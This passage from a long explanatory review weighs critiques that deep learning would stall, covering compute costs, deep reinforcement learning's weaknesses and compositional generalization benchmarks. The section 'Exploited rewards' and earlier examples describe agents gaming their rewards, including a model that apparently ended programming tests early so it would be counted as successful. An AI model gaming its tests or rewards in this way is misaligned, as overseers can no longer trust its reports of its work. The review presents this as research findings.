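### Cheaper every year for the same result

Record-setting models cost more each year because their makers use more compute than anyone has before. This can hide the fact that repeating the previous year's result costs less each year, as algorithms improve and chips get cheaper.

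In 2018, training a network to AlexNet's level took 1/25 as much compute as in 2012. Lohn and Musser cited this figure to argue that better algorithms could not make up for a slowdown in compute, which had grown far faster over the same period. Algorithms for language models have improved more quickly. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that they cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 25-fold saving would take two and a half years instead of six, and a result that costs $100 million today would cost about $8 million in two years, even if chip prices don't fall.

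Manso's estimate of fourfold annual growth in compute, combined with the 3.5-fold annual gain in efficiency, implies about 14-fold growth a year in what the compute can do. That is slightly more than the growth from compute alone under OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling trend, which suggests why progress did not slow when that trend did. The two estimates come from different samples, so the product is only a rough guide.

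Thompson and colleagues had called for this kind of improvement, writing that deep learning would stagnate unless it found ways to improve without using more compute. Developers used the savings to train more capable models, and they also increased their compute.

The forecast of carbon emissions has also become less severe. In 2021 the group estimated that training a network to 5 percent error on ImageNet would emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. Manso's talk, which relied on estimates from 2022, associated the same emissions with 3 percent error. Actual models emitted far less. Lohn and Musser cite an estimate of 552 tons for GPT-3, equal to 460 round trips by air between San Francisco and New York, and note that about six times as many people flew that route every day, even in 2020. They still expected emissions to become enormous if compute kept growing at the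 same rate.

### "If current trajectories hold"

The group can fairly reply that it never predicted anyone would spend the sums in its table. The 2020 paper says its authors did not expect anyone to use that much compute, because the cost would be prohibitive. Its conclusion rules out the milestones only "if current trajectories hold". The 2021 article asks whether extrapolating so far is reasonable and answers "Yes and no". It says it would be unreasonable to assume that researchers would follow the curve to the end. The group used the curve to show how much more efficient the field needed to become.

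This is a good defence of the table, but it makes the larger claim hard to test. The paper would be right if researchers found the more efficient methods it said they would need, or if rising costs stopped progress. It could be wrong only if people kept improving performance by using much more compute, and for language models they did. Thompson was also less guarded outside the paper. In August 2020, MIT News quoted him as saying of the trend, "It's unsustainable," in an article that put the cost of GPT-3 at a minimum of $4.6 million.

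A critic on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, harshly attacked the 2020 paper for ignoring earlier work on scaling. The paper's 97 references do not include the scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues had published six months earlier, although both teams were asking how performance depends on compute. The critic later grudgingly conceded that the revised version of July 2022 acknowledged that research and tried to defend its own approach. The omission matters because a fit across published papers mixes many designs, datasets and purposes. Kaplan's team varied the size of one kind of network under controlled conditions, which gives a far better idea of how much the next increase in compute will improve performance.

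*A Model for Estimating the Economic Costs of Computer Vision Systems* (Thompson et al., 2024) is closer to the supermarket's problem. It combines scaling laws with the economics of IT to estimate the cost of reaching a desired level of accuracy. It also allows for transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task is reused to help with another. The cost model is meant to help firms and researchers decide whether a system is worth building, and the answer can differ from user to user.

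Progress still depends on compute, so a slowdown in spending could hold it back. Whitfill and colleagues modelled such a slowdown in November 2025. They measured progress by the time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. It had doubled about every seven months since 2019, while compute also grew at a steady rate. They assumed that algorithms improve only through experiments that need compute, so in their model halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's spending forecasts, systems would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years.

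The researchers tested one assumption on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but share the same algorithms. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top of the range. The researchers did not consider this evidence decisive. Their model also assumes that AI systems will not take over enough of the research to speed up progress without more compute. If they do, the delays could shrink or disappear.

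## The argument from reinforcement learning's need for trial and error

Piekniewski exempted game-playing programs from his complaint that extra compute brings little improvement. These programs use reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a reward signal. Deep reinforcement learning, which combines this method with deep networks, had produced AlphaGo and a program that learned dozens of Atari games from the screen. Some people thought it the most promising route to general intelligence, but researchers who worked with it every day knew that it needed enormous amounts of practice and often failed for no obvious reason. If those faults were permanent, its successes would be confined to games and simulators, where programs can easily get that much practice.

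### The learning loop

Researchers call the learner an agent. It observes the state of its environment, such as the picture on a game screen, and chooses an action, such as pushing the joystick left. The environment then changes to a new state and returns a reward, a single number such as the points just scored. The rule that picks an action for each state is the policy. In the deep version a neural network supplies the policy, and training adjusts the network's parameters to increase the total reward that the agent can expect:

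E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, E means the average over many plays, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a point scored 100 steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point scored now.

Learning by trial and error takes a lot of experience. A labelled photograph comes with the right answer, but a reward only measures how well the agent did, not what it should have done instead. If a point arrives after 200 moves, the algorithm has to work out which of them earned it, and it can do so only by comparing many plays. The agent's data also depend on its current policy, so an agent that never gets past the first room of a game learns nothing about the second. It therefore has to spend some time on actions that look worse than the ones it knows. Too much experimenting produces useless data, while too little can leave the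 agent stuck with a poor policy.

The network also starts out knowing nothing. The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* compared it to a person who has never played any game and whose friend explains a board game's legal moves but not its goal or scoring. After weeks and thousands of games, this person barely manages to win.

### What Irpan complained about

Alex Irpan worked on robot learning at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. He wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018) that when people asked whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't. He thought this answer was right at least 70 percent of the time.

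His first example was Atari. Researchers score each game so that human performance counts as 100 percent, then take the median over 57 games. Rainbow, a DeepMind program from 2017, passed a median of 100 percent after about 18 million frames. That is about 83 hours of play at 60 frames a second, for games that most people pick up within a few minutes. The previous record holder had needed 70 million frames, and DQN, the original Atari program, had not reached 100 percent after 200 million, or more than 900 hours. Simulated robots needed between 100,000 and 10 million steps to learn simple movements, even when the program received the exact position and speed of every joint.

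Other methods often worked better than deep reinforcement learning. In 2012 researchers had controlled similar simulated robots in nearly real time, without any training, by using the physics simulator to plan ahead. An ordinary search program could beat DQN at Atari by trying out moves in the game's emulator. Irpan admitted that these comparisons were unfair because both methods had a perfect model of the environment, but that unfairness doesn't matter to someone who just wants a working robot.

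The next complaint was about rewards. A sparse reward, given only when the agent reaches the goal, is often too rare to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards for partial progress, a practice called shaping, and agents find ways to collect them without doing the job. In a boat-racing game, an agent scored more by collecting power-ups than by finishing the race. A robot arm that was supposed to lift a red Lego block was rewarded for the height of the block's bottom face, so it tipped the block over. Salesforce trained a program to write summaries that scored well on ROUGE, an automatic measure of summary quality. The program got the highest score, but its summaries were strings of broken sentences, and the company used a different model.

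Irpan thought that an agent more often got stuck. One simulated two-legged robot, rewarded for forward speed, learned to move along on its back. He guessed that it first learned that falling forward earned more reward than standing still, then that a hard push turned the fall into a backflip, and that by then it was easier to keep going upside down than to learn to run.

Irpan's last complaint was that results depended on luck. He trained an agent ten times to balance a pendulum, one of the easiest tests available, changing only the random seed. The seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so it determines the network's initial parameters and the agent's early exploratory actions. Three runs failed, and by the field's standards this counted as working. He had expected to reproduce one published algorithm in two or three weeks, but it took him six, partly because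 he could not tell a bug from bad luck.

Irpan's essay did not predict a stall. He wrote that he saw "no reason why deep RL couldn't work, given more time", and told people with problems to solve to ask him again in a few years. He described the state of the method and made no claim about its rate of progress or its ceiling. Marcus used similar evidence to draw the stronger conclusion that what these programs learn is superficial.

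### Noise and altered games

Irpan's account of unstable results relied partly on *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017), a controlled study that ran a standard algorithm called TRPO ten times on the two-legged robot, changing only the random seed. Henderson's team split the runs into two groups of five and found a statistically significant difference between the groups' averages (p = 0.0016), even though the algorithm was the same. Irpan pointed out that someone could get such a gap by choosing the seeds carefully, but this doesn't remove the concern, because some papers reported only their best few runs. According to *How Many Random Seeds* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson's team reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

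Details that papers often left out affected scores as much as luck did. Henderson and colleagues compared three published programs for TRPO on the two-legged robot, using the same network sizes, and got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205. Replacing a small network with a larger one lowered the score of another algorithm, PPO, from 2,201 to −1,180. The ranking of algorithms also changed with the task. DDPG scored about four times as much as TRPO on the two-legged robot, but only about half as much on a one-legged hopper.

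These results raised doubt about whether reported progress was real, because a researcher who compared a new method with a weak version of an old one, over a few lucky runs, could report an improvement that did not exist. Henderson's team did not claim that this had happened throughout the field. They asked for more runs, significance tests and full disclosure of settings.

Marcus's evidence was about transfer between tasks and came from researchers at Vicarious, an AI company. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, a more efficient successor to DQN, on a version of Breakout, the game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. They then changed the game and tested A3C without further training, both on the raw picture and on a picture with the objects marked. They compared it with their own system, the Schema Network, which learns rules of cause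 and effect about objects and plans backwards from a desired reward.

| Change to Breakout | A3C, picture only | A3C, objects marked | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Target that moves when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The table is weaker evidence than it looks because Kansky and colleagues did not report A3C's score on the unchanged game, so it doesn't show how much of A3C's weakness came from the changes. A3C's scores also varied widely between plays, and the table averages only its best two training attempts out of five. Another of their tests gives clearer evidence. They trained both systems until they stopped improving on a game in which some colors of brick earned a point and others lost one, then put all the good bricks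 on one side. A3C showed no preference for that side and averaged −3.8 when given the picture and 1.6 when given marked objects, while the Schema Network averaged 5.8.

The result supports Marcus's view that A3C had not learned what a paddle or a wall is. It supports his proposed remedy less well, because a separate vision system supplied the Schema Network with its objects and because, as Marcus acknowledged in a footnote, the network apparently could not handle many different games as DeepMind's system could.

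### Less practice, harder games

Sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a system needs, improved quickly. One test allows a program about two hours of play in each of 26 Atari games. *EfficientZero*, the system in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), reached a median of 116 percent of the human score and a mean of 190 percent. DQN had reached a median of 96 percent and a mean of 220 percent on the same games with 500 times as much data. The means overstate both programs' typical performance because a few games with huge scores pull them up. EfficientZero beat the human score in only 14 of the 26 games.

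EfficientZero's two hours of practice were about a fortieth of the 83 hours Rainbow had needed four years earlier, though the two programs played different sets of games. EfficientZero learned a model of each game and used it to plan. Irpan had called this approach promising in 2018, but thought that learning good models from images was usually too hard. In 2023 a program called BBF reached human level on the same two-hour test without such a model. DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in 2025, practised mostly inside a model it had learned, and used the same settings on more than 150 tasks. Without human examples, it also learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes a long chain of steps.

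Games with rare rewards were solved sooner. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game set in an underground pyramid, a player has to cross a room full of dangers before earning any points, and the original DQN scored nothing. Piekniewski's October 2018 update mentioned the game as unsolved. He added a correction on 1 November because OpenAI had beaten the game by giving the agent a bonus for reaching states it could not predict. He read this as support for his view that machines need to predict the world. In January he added that a team at Uber had also solved the game. Uber's program saved promising positions and returned to them, which is easy in an emulator but mostly impossible elsewhere. These results did not refute Irpan's doubt that anyone would soon find an exploration method that works everywhere.

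Chen Tessler, then at the Technion in Israel, replied to Irpan two years after the essay. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* argued that the field had by then tackled most of Irpan's problems and could train robust agents that generalized to new domains. In one success of the period, OpenAI's robot hand learned to handle a Rubik's Cube by practising in a simulator that varied its physics at random. Irpan (2020), in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, objected that people had spent a year finding out which variations the simulator needed, so the result showed little about robot learning in general.

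Brittleness lasted longest, even in Go, the method's most famous success. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mainly by playing against itself. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and their collaborators reported training an opponent solely to beat it. The opponent won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at settings stronger than any human player. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not react until it was too late. Human amateurs could copy this strategy. Researchers then trained KataGo on such positions, but newly trained opponents could still beat it.

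This confirms part of what Marcus said about Breakout. A program can play better than any person in common positions and still lack a concept, in this case a surrounded group, that would carry over to unusual ones. But KataGo became stronger than people in ordinary play despite this flaw, so the flaw is poor evidence for a stall.

Luck also still affects results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length guide published in August 2026, warns that a good result from one lucky seed is not evidence, and cites Henderson's study.

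### Starting from a language model

The most important change was that researchers stopped training reinforcement learning systems from scratch. In 2018 Irpan had listed this as one of several possible developments, noting that the first version of AlphaGo learned to imitate human moves before it practised by trial and error. Language models made this approach far more general.

For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. A network with random parameters would almost never earn a reward by trial and error, because with 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers. Pretraining in effect solves most of this exploration problem in advance, because a pretrained model already writes sensible answers, and some of them are right and can be reinforced.

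Irpan (2024) wrote that deep reinforcement learning from scratch "was insane" but had been a useful way of testing methods, and that he had always expected reinforcement learning to be applied on top of models trained by other means. This had happened, as he had wished, but he was not happy about it. In the usual second stage of training a chatbot, people's ratings of replies supply the reward, and colleagues told him that almost any reinforcement learning algorithm gave acceptable results if the ratings were good. It was also hard to justify looking for better algorithms when more pretraining was a better use of the compute.

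Reinforcement learning soon became important again. Irpan (2018) had quoted an online comment by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, that reinforcement learning "must be forced to work". Karpathy's review of 2025, quoted in Willison (2025), describes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as the new major stage in training language models. A program can check these rewards, for example by testing whether a mathematics answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. Karpathy wrote that models trained this way "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans", including breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. He pointed to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, for examples. Such training brought large gains in mathematics.

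This success fits the favourable conditions that Irpan listed in 2018, based on the few cases where the method had worked. Experience should be almost unlimited, and the reward should be clear, easy to learn from and hard to cheat. Mathematics and programming come close to meeting these conditions because a computer can check millions of attempts at almost no cost. Many other jobs, such as giving legal advice or running a meeting, have no automatic check.

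A skeptic could object that the need for experience has only moved from trial and error to text, since a language model processes far more text than a person could read in many lifetimes before it earns its first reward. The objection is fair as a comparison with human learning, but it does little to support the claim that progress would stall, because the text already existed, while real-world practice has to happen one trial at a time. The original comparison also favored people, who have spent years learning about ladders, walls and falling objects before they first play an Atari game.

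### Exploited rewards

Better starting points have not fixed the problem with rewards, because training increases whatever number the designer supplies, and that number is nearly always a stand-in for what the designer wants. Passing a set of tests, for example, stands in for writing correct code. In March 2025 OpenAI described a model that, while training on programming tasks, found a way to quit early and be counted as successful without running all the tests. This is the same failure as the tipped Lego block, but harder to notice. The block was visibly upside down, while finding that a program cheats may require reading hundreds of lines of code.

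Irpan explained in 2020 why this cannot easily be automated. Either a person checks that the agent is not exploiting the reward, or people's ratings define the reward, and both require human labor, as labelling photographs does. More capable agents do not remove the problem, because they can find loopholes that weaker ones would miss. Models have so far kept improving at mathematics and programming while exploiting some of their rewards, though the exploitation limits how far people can trust their results.

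### Irpan's forecasts, and robots

Irpan became more optimistic about AI in general. He has published forecasts for artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system that matches or exceeds people at almost all economically valuable work.

| Year of forecast | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Share of progress due to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2045 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |
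| 2020 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 | 65% |
| 2024 | 2028 | 2045 | 2070 | 80% |

He said the dates were driven by gut feeling. In 2020 he wrote that deep reinforcement learning had improved only "a little faster than I expected", while learning from unlabelled data had improved much faster. By 2024 he thought it more likely than not that scaling would be enough, and he asked for evidence that the scaling laws had failed rather than arguments that they must fail. So one of the best-known critics of reinforcement learning did not think its faults were a barrier to deep learning as a whole.

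Irpan's own field, robotics, has benefited least from the new recipe. A robot cannot practise faster than real time, it breaks things when it fails, and someone has to put the objects back after each attempt. Practice in simulation avoids these problems, but its usefulness depends on how well the simulator matches the world. In 2024 Irpan reported that robot learning had shifted towards imitation learning, in which a network copies recorded human demonstrations, because it was easier to work with and made better use of compute. Some developers have since pretrained their systems on recordings of other robots and on first-person video filmed by people, so that they need much less data from the robot they want to control.

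Where roboticists do use trial and error, people still do much of the work. Song (2026) argued in *Robotics RL is often imitation learning in disguise* that researchers put their own expertise into the system when they shape the rewards, order the exercises, choose the starting positions and design the environment. In *The art of robot reinforcement learning*, Elle, a doctoral student who trains robot hands and arms, described a constant battle with strange simulator physics and settings that stop working after small changes. Both accounts are practitioners' impressions and give no failure rates, but they closely match what Irpan wrote in 2018.

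## The argument from compositionality: new combinations of known parts

Critics of reinforcement learning complained that it needs too much practice. Marcus had a deeper worry, that no realistic amount of data would teach a network to go beyond its examples. His networks trained on even numbers turned 15 into 14, an error that follows almost directly from how they learned.

The networks had one input unit and one output unit for each binary digit, so the number 15 switched on the units for 8, 4, 2 and 1. Every number in training was even, so the input unit for 1 was always off. Training changes a connection in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from, so the connections from a unit that is always off never change. The networks also learned to keep the last output unit off. Learning to copy the other digits didn't help, because the networks learned each output separately instead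 of learning one "copy" rule for all of them. Extra units or layers gave them more ways to fit the even numbers but no information about the last digit. Marcus also tried first training the networks on odd numbers in a different context, which didn't help either.

The answer 14 is not unreasonable, because two rules fit the training examples equally well: "copy the number" and "copy the number, but end it with a 0". People choose the simpler rule because they can represent a relationship that holds for any value, as in algebra, which Marcus thought networks could not do.

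He cared about this because of language. Someone who hears "John pilked a football to Mary" can tell that "Eliza pilked the ball to Alec" is also a proper sentence. Researchers call this ability to handle new combinations of separately learned parts compositional generalization. The cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued in 1988 that neural networks lacked it.

If the critics were right that networks only fill in between their training examples, each small gain in reliability would require ever more data, because words combine in far more ways than any collection of text can contain. Tsimenidis (2020) took this view to its extreme in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, calling the failure of networks at extrapolation "absolute" and arguing that in an open-ended world more training data would "only broaden the range of interpolation".

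### Learning to jump twice

Lake and Baroni (2017) tested the idea on the networks of the day in *Generalization without systematicity*, and Marcus cited their results as support. Their test used SCAN, a small language they invented, in which a learner translates commands into sequences of actions. It has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 possible commands, none longer than nine words.

In the command "jump opposite left after walk around left", the word "after" reverses the order, so the learner has to deal with the walking first. "Around left" means turning left and then doing the action, repeated four times, which gives eight actions. "Opposite left" means turning left twice and then doing the action, which gives three more. The full answer has 11 actions, and it counts as correct only if all of them are right.

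Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and keep a running summary of it. These networks were the leading approach to machine translation at the time. The researchers tried 180 designs, training each one five times for every experiment, and varied which commands they held back for the test.

| Commands held back for the test | What the networks saw in training | Best average score |
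|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | The other four fifths | 99.8% |
| All that need 24 to 48 actions | All that need up to 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left" | "Turn left" alone, and all other commands | 90.3% |
| All combinations with "jump" | "Jump" alone, and all other commands | 1.2% |

The networks did generalize on the random split. When Lake and Baroni trained one on only 4 percent of the commands, it still got about 93 percent of the rest right. But the networks had nearly always seen the parts of a test command in similar contexts during training.

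The networks' results for "turn left" and "jump" differed because of how each action appeared in training. Turning left is also part of commands such as "walk left", so it appeared in the middle of many training sequences. The jump action appeared only as the whole answer to "jump". Lake and Baroni compared the network's internal codes for different commands, using a measure on which 1 means the same direction. The code for "run" was close to those for "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), while the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network had not grouped jumping with the other actions, so what it had learned about running twice did not carry over to jumping twice.

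Adding examples of "jump" in combination to the training data improved accuracy, but slowly. The network got 38.3 percent of the other combinations right with eight examples, 77.8 percent with 16, and 88.4 percent with 32. A system that had found the rule would need at most one. Some errors were also very unlike a person's. One network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

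In a small translation experiment, Lake and Baroni added 1,000 copies of "I am daxy" and its French equivalent to a network's training data. The network correctly translated only one of eight simple sentences containing "daxy", but all eight containing "tired", a word it had seen in 80 different constructions. They suspected that this weakness helped explain why networks need so much data, which connects the experiment to the claim about a stall.

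### Was the test fair?

Lake and Baroni themselves objected that the "jump" test may be too opaque for a machine that knows nothing else, because nothing in the training data indicates that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking. As with the number 14, the data leave the answer open, and people settle it with knowledge from elsewhere.

The test of longer sequences is also flawed, because it measures more than length. According to *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020), about 80 percent of its commands contain a pattern such as "walk around left thrice", which on its own takes 24 actions and therefore never appears in training. In *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), Bastings, Baroni and colleagues found that SCAN does not always capture the kind of generalization it was designed to test, and that models that did well on it often did worse when they had to turn actions back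 into commands.

These flaws did not explain the whole failure. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) held back new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right", from training and confirmed the original conclusion. Convolutional networks, common in image recognition, did better than recurrent ones. But *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) noted that their errors were unsystematic, so they had not fully mastered any of the rules. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), a review of this research, described recurrent networks as generalizing in a "fuzzy, similarity-based way".

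### A harder test with real questions

SCAN's vocabulary is so small that a failure on it might mean little for real language. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced a larger test called CFQ. It contains 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people who make them, and the system has to translate each one into a formal database query.

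They called the basic rules for building a question its atoms, and the ways of combining them its compounds. A system might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then face "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" Every part is familiar, but the combination is new. To measure how new a test set is, Keysers and colleagues compared how often each item occurs in the two sets:

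D = 1 − Σ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)

Here pₖ is the share of item k in the training set and qₖ its share in the test set. D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have nothing in common. For atoms they set α to 0.5, which treats the two sets alike. For compounds they set it to 0.1, because whether a compound occurs in training at all matters more than how often. If a compound becomes 100 times rarer in training, its term shrinks by about 37 percent, but if it disappears from training, the term drops to zero.

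A computer search then divided the questions so that the atoms were almost equally common in both sets (D of 0.02 or less) while the compounds differed as much as possible (D of about 0.7). The training set still had about 96,000 questions. Three kinds of network scored between 97.4 and 98.5 percent on a random split but averaged 14.9, 17.9 and 18.9 percent on the hard splits. The last two scores came from transformers, so the new design alone had not solved the problem. The most common mistake was to leave out part of the question, such as the word "female" in a question about a female film producer.

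The accuracy of all three fell steadily as the compounds in the two sets grew further apart, and Keysers and colleagues concluded that this divergence seemed to capture the core of the difficulty. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) undermines that conclusion but not the low scores. It found that across 24 datasets, transformers did better as the compounds diverged more (a correlation of 0.94). A large divergence can mean that the test demands more generalization, but it can also mean that the training set gives the network broader support. How well a network combines parts therefore depends a great deal on which examples it has seen.

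### Breaking a command into pieces

Specialized systems, some of which worked out the grammar as explicit rules, reached perfect scores on SCAN by 2020. A general language model nearly matched them two years later, without any training on the task.

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on computer code. They first gave the model a prompt with eight worked examples of splitting a long command into shorter ones. The model would split "look around right thrice and walk twice" into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". They then had the model translate these commands in order, using a prompt with 14 examples of translated commands. They added each answer to the prompt, so the model could use its answer to "look right" when translating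 "look around right".

On the test of longer sequences, this method got 99.7 percent right, failing on only 13 commands. In one of them it repeated a turn nine times instead of 12, and in seven it read "after" as "and". Without the splitting, the model scored 16.2 percent with the same 14 examples, even though it wrote out intermediate steps before answering, a practice called chain of thought.

The researchers chose the 14 examples to cover the meaning of everything in SCAN. A skeptic can rightly say that they supplied both the grammar and the idea of solving the pieces in order. But the first of Marcus's ten concerns was that networks need thousands of examples, and this network learned a small language from 22 examples and applied it to thousands of commands longer than any of them.

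*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to CFQ. The model first analysed the grammar of each question, and a program used the analysis to pick examples from a pool of 1,000, about 1 percent of the training set. The model then translated a series of simpler questions before the full one.

| System on CFQ's hard splits | Average score |
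|---|---|
| T5-base, pretrained and then fine-tuned on the full training set | 34.6% |
| T5-large, trained the same way | 40.9% |
| T5-3B, trained the same way | 49.5% |
| Best specialized system | 90.9% |
| Prompting with pieces | 95.0% |

The three T5 models are ordinary language models of increasing size, so scale helped but did not come close to solving the problem by itself.

CFQ had been public for more than two years by then, so the test questions might have been in the model's training data. Drozdov and colleagues thought this unlikely to explain the result, because simpler prompts did worse and because the simpler questions the model solved along the way were new. The first reason is not decisive, since simple prompting still scored 80.8 percent on 500 questions from one of the splits, against 94.4 for the full method, and 80.8 is well above what T5 achieved on that split after training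 on the full training set. The second reason is stronger, because memorizing the answer to the full question would not produce correct answers to new, simpler ones.

In 2017, Lake and Baroni had suggested another remedy: exposing a network to many small worlds with similar rules, so that it would learn to look for rules. They tried something close to this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), where they trained a network on a constantly changing stream of compositional tasks, a method they called meta-learning for compositionality. They compared the network with people and concluded that neural networks can achieve human-like systematicity when training aims directly at that skill. This answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that networks as such lack the ability, but it is not evidence that ordinary training on text produces that ability.

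### Multiplying longer numbers

By 2023 the debate had moved to tasks in which a system must chain many steps without error. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested models on whole-number multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about picking numbers from a list. Multiplication is a useful test because the rule schoolchildren learn for it works on numbers of any length. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 percent of the time, and ChatGPT 55 percent. Accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew.

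The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. The model became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Writing out every step of the school method in the training examples did not change this. The team also kept training long after the scores had stopped rising, because networks sometimes begin to generalize long after they have memorized their examples. That run cost $50,000 and did not produce this delayed generalization.

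To find out how GPT-3 got its right answers, Dziri and colleagues represented each problem as a graph of intermediate results. For 7 × 49, these include 7 × 9 = 63, the 3 written down and the 6 carried, then 7 × 4 = 28 and 28 + 6 = 34, which gives 343. Partial calculations from the problems GPT-3 solved had appeared in its training data more often than those from the problems it got wrong. The team concluded that the model was largely matching patterns it had already seen. When it multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size it had not trained on, 82.3 percent of its correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the written working.

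They also argued that if each step has a probability ε of going wrong, and mistakes are independent, the chance of getting n steps right is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 percent, all 100 steps are right only about 37 percent of the time. Long multiplication makes this worse because the number of single-digit products grows with the square of the numbers' length. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test suite with numbers of up to 15 digits, is designed to isolate this difficulty.

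The formula is correct, but it also applies to a person working by hand, and Dziri and colleagues said it covers any system that estimates the steps. It sets no fixed limit on transformers' accuracy. If ε falls to 0.1 percent, a 100-step calculation succeeds 90 percent of the time, and a system that checks its work can catch some of its mistakes. Dziri and colleagues acknowledged that they lacked the budget and the access to GPT-4 to extend the experiment.

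### Current models, with and without written steps

Later models have raised the limit. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now solve more than 90 percent of three-digit multiplications without writing any steps, but even the best models still can't solve five-digit ones without writing out the steps.

*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared the same models with written reasoning set to the maximum and with little or none. An answer counted as correct only if its first 15 significant digits were right.

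| Model | Maximum reasoning | Little or no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.8% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.2% | 18.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 63.6% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.2% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 13.6% |

GPT-5 did no better than the others without written steps but nearly mastered the task with them. Gemini 2.5 Pro still got more than half the answers wrong when it used written steps. A model therefore needs written steps and also has to use them well, which GPT-3 had not learned to do in the 2023 experiments.

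Reinforcement learning seems to be one way to teach it. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes networks that first learned multiplication by predicting text, with the full working shown in only a small share of the examples. After this stage, some still got almost nothing right. Reinforcement learning then quickly raised their accuracy, in some cases to 100 percent, and their answers grew longer as accuracy rose. It worked only if the network had gained at least a slight grasp of the task in the first stage.

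### A general rule, or a wider training space?

A defender of Marcus can argue that the models have just seen more examples. Three-digit numbers form only 810,000 pairs, few enough for a fine-tuning run to cover, while five-digit numbers form 8.1 billion. Models lose the ability to multiply without written steps between these two sizes, as one would expect if they relied on familiar cases. A system that had learned the rule should succeed at every length or at none, and Lake and Baroni judged their recurrent networks by this same all-or-nothing standard. GPT-5 gets about one product in 50 wrong, even with all the reasoning it is allowed.

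The models' errors are evidence against pure memorization. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) examined multiplication by Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The small models did better on problems that appear in ordinary text, a sign of memory. The larger models' answers were more often off by an exact multiple of ten, as happens when people make slips in long multiplication, and these models also had more trouble with carrying. Both patterns suggest that the larger models were following a procedure but making mistakes in it.

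*Close enough?* (2026) found something similar in small open models. On one set of three-digit problems, only 26.5 percent of the answers were right, but 91 percent of the wrong hundreds digits had the right parity (odd or even). Guessing would get the parity right about 45 percent of the time. The model had learned part of the rule, and it reliably got a digit's parity right long before it reliably got the digit right.

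The choice between learning a rule and widening the training space is less stark when a model writes out its steps. A model that breaks a ten-digit multiplication into single-digit products has seen each of these small problems many times. The network still interpolates, as Marcus said it would, but the steps together can solve problems far outside its training data. People do much the same when they multiply on paper. The training space is therefore still a fair guide to what these networks do in a single pass, but a poor guide to what they can do when they write out their steps. Marcus had written that there was "as yet" no general solution within deep learning, but much of the later improvement came from larger networks, better prompts and more training.

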